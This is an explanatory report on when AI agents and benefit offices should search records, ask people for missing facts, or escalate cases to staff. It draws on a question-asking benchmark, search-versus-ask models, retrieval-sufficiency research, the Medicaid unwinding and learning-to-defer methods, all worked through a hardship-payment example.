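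Δ(*h*) = minₓ max { loss of plan *x* without *h*, loss of plan *x* with *h* }

An agent that hasn't asked about *h* must commit to one plan *x*. The formula finds the plan whose worse outcome is least bad and gives that outcome. Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but a road on it may be closed, and the best route that avoids the road is 120 km. The safe choice is the longer route, which is 20% longer than necessary if the road is open, so the regret of not knowing is 0.2. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero, which is equivalent to the quick test.

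The benchmark pairs many of the facts that matter with "twins", facts of the same form that sound just as important but have zero regret. For example, vehicle 2's return time is the twin of vehicle 1's. An agent that asks about everything will learn both times, while one that works out what its plan depends on should ask only about vehicle 1.

A fact such as the ride limit can start to matter once other facts are known. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate each regret twice, once assuming that the agent has only the records and once assuming that it has learned every other hidden fact.

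| Hidden fact in the ride-planning task | Regret with only the records | Regret with every other fact known |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |

An agent should recalculate the ranking of its questions after every answer. If it ranked them only once, at the start, it would put vehicle 1's return at the top and never ask about the ride limit. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that does something similar with a user's preferences. It next asks about whatever could reduce the regret most, and stops when the regret is acceptable or further questions would be too burdensome.

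### What Ask2Decide found

The "operator", who plays the respondent and holds the hidden facts, can send at most 15 messages per task. Tang and colleagues score the agent's first plan, then allow up to two revisions if the operator rejects it. They tested four models with a simulated operator and ran each task again with all the hidden facts supplied at the start.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts supplied | Facts that mattered, learned | Twins learned |
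|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models were given all the facts, only 5–28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, so they could mostly do the planning and failed because they hadn't learned the facts they needed. But the researchers chose to hide facts that would spoil a plan made from the records alone, which partly explains the size of the gap. The table therefore can't show how often the facts missing on an ordinary day would ruin a plan.

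The two columns on the right are more informative because they include the twins as a comparison. The three models that asked regularly learned the facts that mattered only 5–11 percentage points more often than the twins, and even for GPT-6.1 Sol the margins of error overlap. On the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan, the preference for facts that mattered disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions in each of these tasks and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Asking more questions would not have fixed that. Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver used to score the plans could also rank an agent's possible questions by regret, but they haven't tested this.

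The researchers also studied how people reply to the agent. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the 43 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. Often they wrote only that the plan was wrong. A language model playing the operator with the same notes, but not tuned to resemble people, left the fact out of only 7% of such replies. The researchers therefore tuned the simulated operator for the main tests to imitate the participants, and it left the fact out 48% of the time.

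The participants had the hidden facts in front of them, along with a check of each plan. Claimants and customers have no such help and may well leave out more. An office that decides first and relies on complaints to correct its mistakes should expect many people to say only that the decision is wrong. It also shouldn't trust a test in which a simulated claimant supplies the missing payslip as soon as something goes wrong.

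### Guessed costs, and the people who bear them

A real office would have to guess many of these figures. Fletcher and Stevenson point out that a decision-maker can't compare the benefit of information with its price unless both are on one scale, and nobody has a reliable price in pounds for a missed rent payment. This matters less when an enquiry is cheap. With 70% of the claimants eligible, a letter is worthwhile as long as a wrong payment costs more than £25, so the office could overestimate that cost twelvefold and still be right to send one. The cost of a wrong refusal could fall from £500 to about £129 before refusing became the better default. Expensive enquiries leave less room for error. If the office had to make a £60 home visit, with the same 80% chance of success, it would gain only if a wrong payment cost more than £250, so it would need good evidence for its £300 estimate.

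A harder problem is that the office bears the cost of a wrong payment, while the claimant bears the cost of a wrong refusal. An office that counted only its own money would put the cost of a wrong refusal at zero. It would then refuse all 120 claims, and the income figure would be worth nothing under the same formula. An office can therefore follow the method correctly and never ask anyone for the missing figure.

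The office and the claimant also differ in how well they can absorb a loss, which an average doesn't show. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that analysts usually measure the value of information by expected money when the decision-maker is risk-neutral. This suits an office with 1,000 claims a week, because its losses even out. A claimant faces one decision, and may lose her tenancy if she unexpectedly loses £500.

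In a 1980 paper that also appears in the *Readings*, Howard argued that when the risk is death, only the person at risk, or an agent that person has chosen, may ethically use these methods to accept it. A benefit office can't seek each claimant's consent to its error rate, and a £500 loss isn't a risk of death. But his argument suggests that the office should get its figure for a wrong refusal from claimants who have been through one.

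Claimants may also be entitled to be asked, whatever the answer is worth. Many legal systems give people a right to be heard before a public body decides against them. If a claimant has a 1% chance of being eligible and her income figure is worth £5, a letter with an 80% chance of a reply is worth £4 but costs £6. By this calculation the office should refuse her without writing, even though she may have a right to be heard.

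In this example, the office would lose £2 on average by writing to the claimant, but that is a small price for letting her answer before a refusal. The usual objection is that a hearing which almost never changes the outcome wastes everyone's time, including that of claimants further back in the queue. But the 1% is the office's own estimate, based on the factors already on its list, and she may know of one that isn't there. Being able to answer before losing the money is also part of being treated fairly, whatever she says. When the default favours the claimant, this concern about fairness doesn't arise, and the office can skip a pointless question.

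## Searching the records and asking the person who knows

The hardship office can look for a missing income figure with a £1 search, which finds it half the time, or a £6 letter, which gets a reply 80% of the time. Either is better than deciding without the figure, which has an expected loss of £90, so the office has to choose which to try first. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a failed search doesn't change the chance of a reply and that, as before, the chance of eligibility stays at 70% when no income figure turns up.

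| Plan | Cost of enquiries per claim | Claims left without a figure, out of 120 | Expected loss from those, averaged over all 120 | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | £1 | 60 | £45 | £46 |
| Letter only | £6 | 24 | £18 | £24 |
| Both at once | £7 | 12 | £9 | £16 |
| Letter, then a search if nobody replies | £6.20 | 12 | £9 | £15.20 |
| Search, then a letter if the search fails | £4 | 12 | £9 | £13 |

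Searching first finds as many figures as writing first but costs £2.20 less per claim, or £264 less a week. It also saves 60 people from looking for a payslip.

### When to stop searching

A system that finds nothing can search again, with other search terms or in another database. Wang and colleagues work out how the odds change each time. Let *p* be the chance that the value is in the records at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

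*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)ᵏ ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)ᵏ]

The top line is the chance that the value is there, that *k* searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The bottom line is the chance of *k* failures for either reason, because the value isn't there or because every search missed it. With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the results are:

| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
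| Chance that the next search succeeds | 30.0% | 21.4% | 13.6% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The chance falls from 60% to 43% after one failure and to about 4% after five, because each failure makes it less likely that the value is there to find.

An office needs separate estimates of *p*, the share of figures that are on file, and α, the chance that a search finds a figure that is on file. Suppose it knows only that half of its first searches succeed. If half the figures are on file and a search always finds them, a second search is pointless. But if 80% are on file and a search finds 62.5% of those, the first search still succeeds half the time, and a second search after a failed first one succeeds 37.5% of the time. At £1, that second search is well worth trying before sending a £6 letter. The office can estimate α by running the search on claims where it already knows the figure is on file.

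The model also has costs for delay (*w* for each period that the task stays unfinished), for each search (*c*), for interrupting someone with a question (κ), and for that person's time in answering it (η). The person is available in any one period with probability *a*. For an agent that has nothing left to do except find the value, the best plan depends on two numbers of failed searches. After one of them it should send its question, and after the other it should stop searching while the question waits. Searching while the question waits is worthwhile as long as:

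*q*(*k*) × (η + *w*/*a*) > *c*

A successful search saves the person's answering time and the expected wait, which is 1/*a* periods. Wang and colleagues give an example in which *w* and η are both 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. The bracket then equals 3, so a search is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 3.3%. By the table above, an agent waiting for an answer should stop searching after five failures.

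When the agent should ask depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. In the same example, it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three if κ is 8. If κ is 60, it should search six times before asking. The sixth search is worth making only because it might avoid the interruption, so the agent would skip it if it had already asked.

### Asking while there is other work to do

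Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask when it still has other work to do. Suppose κ is now 1, there is an even chance that the value is in the records, and a single search settles whether it is. An agent with no other work should search first, at an average total cost of 3.10, against 3.30 if it asks first. An agent with one period of other work left should ask first, at an average total cost of 3.55, against 3.60 if it searches first. The agent has to do that work anyway, so an answer that arrives in the meantime adds no delay, whereas a search holds the work up.

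The difference is small, and in this example the best first move changes only when *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. But in at least 88% of the settings the researchers tried with repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of questions the person should answer.

The argument for asking early depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If the agent in this example had to stop searching once it asked, searching first would be better, at a cost of 3.60. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, asking early lowers the cost to 3.55 but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A manager who judged agents by how seldom they asked would prefer searching first, despite its higher cost.

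A database search takes seconds, so the hardship office loses nothing by waiting for the result before it writes to the claimant. If a search means waiting three weeks for an employer to reply, the office should write to her the same day and check her identity and bank details in the meantime. It should cancel the letter if the employer answers first. Otherwise the claimant may spend an evening looking for a payslip nobody needs, and the office's software may close her claim when the letter's deadline passes.

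### One person with several questions waiting

When several agents share one person, somebody has to decide which question that person answers first. It would be convenient to give each question a score based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer elsewhere. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score always works, using three tasks and a person who answers one question per period:

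| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records hold the value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, for 7.36 compared with 7.65. The best order changes, even though nothing about A or B has changed, because A's agent can search while the person deals with B. It will probably find its value, which leaves the person free for C. Any score based on A and B alone would put them in the same order both times, so it would be wrong in one case.

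The researchers' own method calculates exactly how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the person, then adds up these amounts. For example, if the person is available half the time and two agents have only their questions left, whichever goes second waits two extra periods on average. If the penalty for each period of delay is 4 for one agent and 1 for the other, the agent with the lower penalty should wait, and sharing the person adds a penalty of 2.

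In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, this method cost 0.07% more than the best possible plan on average, and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking the most urgent question without searching, and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Most of these savings came from weighing search against asking for each task. A version that did this but ignored competition for the person's time cost only about 1% more than the full method. The difference was greater in larger groups, and with 48 tasks the full method cost 12% less than that version.

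Wang and colleagues also tested the method with real agents, built on GPT-6.1 Sol, that had to choose suppliers. When the person was seldom available and searches were expensive, the method saved an average of 11% compared with the version that ignores competition. Savings varied widely across the ten groups of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

The model assumes that the system has the correct values of *p*, α and *a*. When the researchers gave their method wrong estimates of these, its average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, but in the worst case it was 10% too high. The model also assumes, like the hardship example, that every answer and search result is right. The supplier agents recognized all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 bundles of documents that lacked the requirement. The researchers attribute this to how they wrote the documents, which are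 tidier than real records, and don't treat it as a test of the assumption.

### When a search finds something, but not enough

A search for last month's income may return a payslip with no month on it, or a bank statement that shows a payment from an unnamed source. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for such cases. Retrieved material is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the material says he lives in Paris. That is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The material becomes sufficient if it also mentions that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. A language model that applied this test agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

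Models from 2024 declined to answer less often when they were given retrieved documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions, but the models also gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Newer models may well do better.

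Joren and colleagues advise against declining to answer every time the material is insufficient, because the leading models still got 35–62% of those questions right by guessing, using partial clues or drawing on facts learned in training. They combine the sufficiency test with the model's confidence. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%. The compromise is less useful to a benefit office, because a model won't have learned a claimant's wages in training, and a caseworker who has to defend a refusal needs a document to cite.

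A verdict of "insufficient" helps the office write its letter only if the system can also name what is missing. Partial evidence is the hard case. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) trains models on four levels of material for each question: unrelated, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extras. Partial material mentions the right people and topics but lacks a linking fact, as a payslip with no month does. *S2G-RAG* (2026) has a language model judge whether the material is sufficient and requires it to list the missing items if not. The model must base its judgment only on that material.

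*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes Certify, a system that decides whether it can answer a question by checking for each required fact, rather than by judging the evidence as a whole. It first breaks the question into the facts it requires. For example, working out which of two films came out first requires both release dates. Certify searches for one fact at a time and checks that each passage is about the right person or thing. It answers only if it has every fact, and otherwise names the one it lacks. When the researchers deleted a fact from the document collection, Certify named that fact in 87.6% of the cases they could trace. Answers based on the few passages it selected were correct 80% of the time, compared with 57% for answers based on everything the searches had returned.

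Certify's guarantees hold only if its list of required facts is right, and a language model has to write a new list for each question. An office with settled rules already has a list of required inputs, so it can use the same procedure with less risk.

Contradictory material may be even harder. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in a recent fact-checking contest, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence.

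### When the record is wrong or out of date

Sufficient material can still be wrong. Joren and colleagues deliberately allow for this in their definition, because a system can't compare its material with the truth while it is working. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small language models instructed to decline if the material was insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of the time when the answer was missing, but 41.6% of the time when one passage supported a wrong answer. In the recorded answers to the misleading passages, 63% repeated the planted error. Comparing each answer with what the model had learned in training cut the rate to 13.3%, but also lost many correct answers. An office would have to compare the figure with a second record instead.

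In an office, the misleading passage is usually a record that used to be right. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of 892 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and then asked for the current version. A standard search that ranks records by how closely they match the question put an outdated version first 53% of the time, because both versions match about equally well. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version was still among the results, and one of the two language models that read them did worse than it had with the unsorted list.

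Removing superseded versions worked better, as long as the software could identify records that described the same fact. Matching full names did this almost perfectly, but when later records used short forms such as a surname alone, the share of searches that put the current version first fell from 97% to 17%. A benefit office can avoid much of this problem by matching on a claimant's reference number.

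Dates alone may not stop a model from using an old record. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong when given one outdated document, though it had answered them correctly unaided. In another test, the researchers changed only the date of the question, from before the guidance lapsed to after, and the models' answers mostly stayed the same. When the researchers added the date the guidance had stopped applying, the two larger models switched to the current answer in 47 to 50 of 50 cases, though smaller models improved less.

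The office should therefore keep more with an income figure than the name of its source:

| Keep with the figure | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose it is | Claimant's reference number | The system uses another J. Smith's payslip |
| The period it covers, and when it stops being usable | March 2026; not for claims made after 30 April | An agent treats an old figure as current |
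| The source and the date of the search | Payroll database, 3 April | Nobody can check whether the source has changed since |
| A copy of the original entry | Image of the payslip | Staff see only the agent's paraphrase |
| Earlier or conflicting figures, marked as such | £640, replaced by £655 on 2 April | An agent reads both and picks the wrong one |
| Searches that failed | Payroll database, 1 April | The system repeats them, or asks too early |

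The system should keep old figures on file in case a claimant appeals, but it should not show them to the agent making the decision. The value of *k* in the formula above comes from the record of failed searches.

### What to put in a request for information

After its searches, the hardship office still has 60 letters to write each week. One of them might read:

> We need to know your take-home pay for March 2026 to decide your hardship payment. The payment is for people whose income that month was under £1,000. Please send a March payslip, a bank statement that shows your wages or, if you work for yourself, your own record of what you earned and spent. If you don't know the figure or can't get proof, please tick "I don't know" and give us your employer's name, and we will ask them. Please reply by Friday 24 April. If we haven't heard from you by the 17th, we will phone you. If we still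 can't reach you, we will decide using the information we have, and you can send us the figure afterwards.

The letter names one fact because people may not guess which one matters. Even the participants in Ask2Decide, who had the facts in front of them, often left out the one that would have corrected the plan. A request for "details of your circumstances" makes the same omission likely.

There is an exception when two facts matter only together, as with the claimant in the last section whose income and savings were both missing. The office should ask for both in the same letter. If it sent two letters, each with an independent 80% chance of a reply, it would get both answers only 64% of the time.

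Giving the reason lets the claimant correct the office. She may point out that she has a second job, or that the March payment was for work in January. The letter lists the acceptable evidence because a self-employed plumber has no payslip and might give up if it mentioned only payslips.

If the letter has no "I don't know" box, a claimant who doesn't have the figure must guess or not reply. A guess is filed as if it were a fact, and if she doesn't reply, the office can't tell whether she got the letter. The system should record "respondent doesn't know" as a separate status, because reminding her won't help and the next step is to ask somebody else.

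A deadline should be a calendar date, since a claimant whose letter arrived late may not know when a 14-day period began. It must also fall after the evidence exists. If an office asks on 25 March for a March payslip within a week, it may get nothing from people whose employers pay at the end of the month. The letter should also explain what will happen if the claimant doesn't reply.

An agent that asks a question in a chat window needs the same parts, and the software should save the reply in the correct field. If the reply stays only in the conversation, the agent may find the field blank at a later step and ask again.

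### When in a task to ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as a task proceeds. They gave language-model agents 84 versions of tasks with information missing from the instructions, then supplied that information in a message partway through. They expressed the message's timing as a share of the steps the agent needed with full instructions. A missing "goal" meant that the end product was unclear, and a missing "input" meant that the source of data was unspecified, which is the closest match to a missing income figure. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

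| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks with software tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, short tasks with software tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, code repair | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

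In the short tasks, learning the goal almost immediately was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was lost if the agent learned it 30% of the way through or later. An agent that has spent its first steps producing the wrong thing has few left to recover. Learning an input helped less, but the benefit declined more gradually with delay.

An agent that discovers a gap late should still ask, even though the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that any clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. The code-repair results contradict that claim, since agents did clearly better with an answer 90% of the way through than with none. Among the short tasks, only two results fall well below the "never supplied" rate: inputs supplied at 90%, based on 28 combinations of model and task, and missing background knowledge supplied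 at 70%, based on only five. The figures are also noisy. Agents that learned an input at 10% repaired the code more often than agents that had it from the start, which is hard to explain except by chance.

In 300 sessions of simulated office work, the researchers let the agents decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from late 2025. GPT-5.2's questions were more specific than Claude's, but it completed fewer tasks (3% against 11%). The models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence against asking specific questions.

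For the hardship office, these results suggest the agent should confirm what the claimant is applying for when she first gets in touch, and ask for her income as soon as the search fails. It should leave anything that depends on her income, such as the payment amount, until last. If it calculates the payment from an assumed income, someone will have to notice and redo the calculation when the payslip arrives.

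### When nobody replies

After the searches and letters, 12 of the 120 claims still lack an income figure because the claimants haven't replied. The office can't conclude from this that they had something to hide or no longer needed the money, though it may be tempted to.

Researchers in public administration explain much of this silence differently. They use the term administrative burden for the work of finding out a public programme's rules and collecting documents, and for the stress or stigma of applying. This burden falls on eligible people too, often most heavily on those who are ill, move often or read poorly.

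The largest recent example is Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States could not remove anyone from it during the pandemic. When that protection ended on 31 March 2023, more than 94 million people had cover through Medicaid or the related children's programme, according to the *Medicaid Enrollment and Unwinding Tracker* from KFF, a US health policy research organization. States then rechecked everyone's eligibility, a process known as the unwinding. By the end, KFF counted over 56 million people who had renewed their cover and over 25 million who had lost it.

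Most of those who lost cover did so without any finding that they were ineligible. In states with available data, Healthcare Dive reported, 69% had not completed the renewal process. If that share applied everywhere, about 17 million people lost their insurance over paperwork, or roughly one in five of all those whose renewals the states completed. The broadcaster KOZE gave figures for two states partway through:

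| State | Lost cover because the state found them ineligible | Lost cover for procedural reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, to December 2023 | nearly 43,000 | more than 113,000 |
| Washington, to February 2024 | 64,000 | 368,000 |

Nobody knows how many of these people were still eligible, though KFF says many may have been. Some had surely found jobs with insurance and so ignored the letter. But there is good evidence that the process itself caused some people to lose cover. States had out-of-date addresses, and some people didn't understand what they had to do. Federal regulators issued an order to protect children after a fault in automatic renewal systems that had nothing to do with whether parents replied. Some people also enrolled again after losing their cover, which is one reason KFF gives for total enrolment falling by less than the number removed.

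States' results also differed widely. Montana, Utah, Idaho, Oklahoma and Texas removed over half of the people they checked, while North Carolina, Maine, Oregon, California and Connecticut removed under a fifth. Different income limits and populations could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

The pandemic backlog made the numbers unusual, but Larry Levitt of KFF told Fortune (2024) that 1 million to 1.5 million people a month had dropped out of Medicaid even before the pandemic, including many who still qualified. The federal government had expected about 15 million people to lose coverage in the unwinding, nearly half of them for procedural reasons, and both estimates were too low. An office that assumes most eligible people will answer its letters could make a similar mistake.

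The hardship office can work out how much silence would have to mean before it justified a refusal. Silence lowers the chance that a claimant is eligible only if ineligible people are more likely to ignore the letter:

P(eligible | no reply) = 0.7*s* ÷ (0.7*s* + 0.3*t*)

Here *s* is the share of eligible claimants who don't reply, and *t* is the share of ineligible claimants who don't. If both are 20%, the answer stays at 70%, because silence is then no evidence either way. Refusing becomes the better default only if the answer falls below 37.5%, which requires *t* to be more than about 3.9 times *s*. This would happen if, for example, 43% of ineligible claimants ignored the letter but only 10% of eligible ones did.

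That could be true of some offices, but an office can't tell from the number of unanswered letters, because an overall non-reply rate of 20% fits both cases. It has to find out what happened to some of the people who didn't reply, by phoning, visiting, or checking later payroll reports. With only 12 such claims a week, it could follow up every one for three months and have about 150 cases. People it can't reach by any route would still be missing from the estimate, and they may be the ones in most difficulty.

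## Choosing which cases go to staff, and how many staff can take

After its searches and letters, the hardship office still has 12 claims a week with no income figure. It can settle each one by default or send it to a caseworker. A caseworker's review costs £25 and leads to the wrong decision 10% of the time, so escalating every doubtful claim isn't necessarily the safe choice.

### When to escalate

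In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should refuse to classify an item. If a mistake costs 1 and a refusal costs *d*, the machine should refuse when:

1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*) > *d*

Here *x* is the information the machine has about the item, *y* is a possible class, and the maximum is the probability of the most likely class. With *d* at 0.2, the machine refuses every item for which that probability is below 80%.

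Chow's rule gives every refusal the same fixed price. In an office somebody still has to decide the refused case, and that person makes mistakes too. Madras and colleagues took account of this in 2018 when they proposed learning to defer, and Mozannar and Sontag developed the method in 2020. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, state the general rule, which is to give each case to whoever has the lowest expected loss once fees are included. With one system and one group of staff, the system should escalate when:

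*E*[loss if the system decides | *x*] > *E*[loss if staff decide | *x*] + cost of review

For a claimant with a 70% chance of being eligible, the two sides are:

System pays by default: 0.3 × £300 = £90

Staff decide: 0.1 × (0.7 × £500 + 0.3 × £300) + £25 = £44 + £25 = £69

Escalating the last 12 claims saves £21 a claim, or £252 a week, compared with paying them by default. The full plan of a search, then a letter, then a staff review costs an average of £4 + 0.1 × £69 = £10.90 for each of the original 120 claims. Paying the last 12 by default would raise the average to £13.

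The saving from escalation depends on how often caseworkers are wrong. If their error rate is *e*, a review costs an average of £25 + £440*e*, including the cost of mistakes. Paying everyone costs an average of £90 per case, so escalation is more expensive when *e* is above about 14.8%. Even if reviews were free, escalation would be more expensive above 20.5%. This threshold is lower than the 30% error rate from paying everyone because those errors cost £300 each, while some caseworker errors cost £500.

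An average can also hide claims that shouldn't go to staff at all:

| Claim without an income figure | Chance of being eligible | Loss if the system pays | Loss if staff decide, with the £25 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | £90 | £69 | Staff |
| Employee | 90% | £30 | £73 | Pay |
| Self-employed | 50% | £150 | £65 | Staff |

Reviewing an employee's claim costs £43 more than paying it, mostly because a caseworker wrongly refuses one in ten eligible people. Chow's rule with *d* set at the £25 fee would still send these claims to staff, since £30 is more than £25. If half of the 12 claims come from employees and half from self-employed people, the office should send staff only the self-employed claims, which lowers the cost of the plan from £10.90 to £8.75. In a real office, most of the 12 might come from self-employed people, because a payroll search finds employees'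 earnings more easily. With these costs and a 10% error rate, review is worthwhile when the chance of eligibility is between about 11% and 77%.

The office may also learn, by following up people who ignored its letter, that only 40% of them are eligible. Paying them by default would lose an average of £180 a claim, and refusing them would lose £200. A staff review would cost £25 + 0.1 × (0.4 × £500 + 0.6 × £300) = £63, so escalation would save £117 a claim. Caseworkers could be wrong up to 41% of the time before escalation lost more than paying by default. The full plan would cost £10.30 a claim with staff and £22 without them. Escalation saves so much here because 40% is close to the 37.5% threshold, where both defaults lose a lot. The calculation assumes that caseworkers are still right 90% of the time, which is optimistic if someone who never replied has very little in her file.

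A program can learn a deferral rule from past cases if the office knows what the system and staff each decided and which decision was correct. The usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, but the number of wrong decisions changes in jumps, so researchers have the program minimize a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is called consistent if minimizing it leads to the best rule, given enough data.

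The hardship office has so few groups of claims that it could use a table instead of a trained program. Either way it needs the staff error rate, which takes a long time to measure at 12 cases a week. If the office established the truth in 150 reviewed cases, about three months' worth, and found 15 mistakes, the real rate could plausibly be from 6% to 16%. The office still couldn't rule out that escalation was doing harm.

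### Why low confidence is a poor reason to escalate

Many systems send a case to staff whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. This fails badly when a program has replaced the missing fact with a zero, because the system then reports full confidence. It can also fail when the system correctly reports a 70% chance that the claimant is eligible, because the choice should also depend on whether staff could decide better, and they may not be able to.

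If a caseworker sees the same file as the system and can't learn anything more from it, the best she can do is pay everyone, as the system would. The loss is still £90, and the office has spent another £25. Staff reduce the loss only if they can get the missing value or judge better without it.

A caseworker who gets the missing figure by phoning an employer doesn't need better judgment than the system. If she pays by default whenever the call fails, her £25 review is worthwhile as long as she gets the figure in more than 28% of cases (£25 ÷ £90). A caseworker who can't get the figure needs other evidence, perhaps a note from an earlier visit, and enough experience to interpret it.

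Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, make the same point about language-model agents. They argue that the relevant uncertainty is that of the agent and its helper together. In one of their examples, an agent confidently labels a patient with Alzheimer's disease as healthy. A clinician could have supplied the results of further tests, but because the agent was confident, it had no reason to request them.

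The status code on a blank field can be more useful to a deferral rule than the confidence score. If the code is "Asked, no reply", a phone call from staff might work, but staff can't get a value that nobody can measure yet. It could therefore be right to send one claim to staff and not another, even if both have the same 70% chance of eligibility.

### Asking staff for a fact

Learning to defer usually hands the whole decision to a person, so what the system knows may go unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the loss with an example in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four classes a patient belongs to. The system has one fact, from the vital signs, and the doctor has the other, from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the four classes to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No rule that uses the system's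 fact to choose between their verdicts can be right more than half the time. If the doctor instead gives the system the missing fact, the system has both and is always right.

Real cases are less neat, but doctors often have information that a system lacks. Pugnana and colleagues cite the standard risk score for acute bleeding in the gut, which uses nine variables. Doctors may also consider whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

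Their alternative, Learning to Ask, uses one model that works with the ordinary inputs and a second that also receives the expert's input. The system asks the expert when:

*E*[loss without the input | *x*] − *E*[loss with the input | *x*] > τ

The cut-off τ is set so that the system asks for an expert's input in no more than a chosen share of cases. If the limit is 5%, the expert sees the 5% of cases in which their input should help most. That input can be a test result, a written note or the expert's own verdict. Learning to defer is the special case in which the input is a verdict. In experiments with synthetic and real data, Learning to Ask did better than learning to defer when the expert supplied more than a verdict.

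The hardship office could ask a caseworker to phone the employer for the income figure and leave the rest to the system. Suppose the call costs £10 and succeeds half the time. It is worth 0.5 × £90 − £10 = £35, compared with £21 for a full review. If the caseworker does a full review only when the call fails, the expected cost is £10 + 0.5 × £69 = £44.50, compared with £69 for reviewing every claim. A successful call also leaves an income figure on file that somebody can check later.

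### Choosing what staff receive

The best person for a case may depend on which documents the office can send with it, so Montreuil and colleagues have the system choose the person and the extra information together. For each person, the system finds the information that gives the lowest expected loss, including the cost of obtaining it. It then adds each person's fee and chooses the person with the lowest total.

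Suppose the hardship office also has a specialist, and can get a claimant's latest tax return for £8. These figures are again invented:

| Who decides | What they receive | Fees | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss, with fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | File only | £25 | 10% | £69 |
| Caseworker | File and tax return | £33 | 4% | £50.60 |
| Specialist | File only | £45 | 5% | £67 |
| Specialist | File and tax return | £53 | 4% | £70.60 |

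If the office compared how the specialist and the ordinary caseworker would do with only the file, it would choose the specialist. But it can also send the tax return, so it should give both the file and the return to the ordinary caseworker.

Montreuil and colleagues also prove that one natural way of training such a rule doesn't work. In their example, the first expert carries a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and the second carries a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert with no extra information, but the faulty method combines each expert's two penalties into one score, 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second, and so picks the second. An office could make the same mistake by judging a caseworker on her average across every kind of file, including kinds it would never send her.

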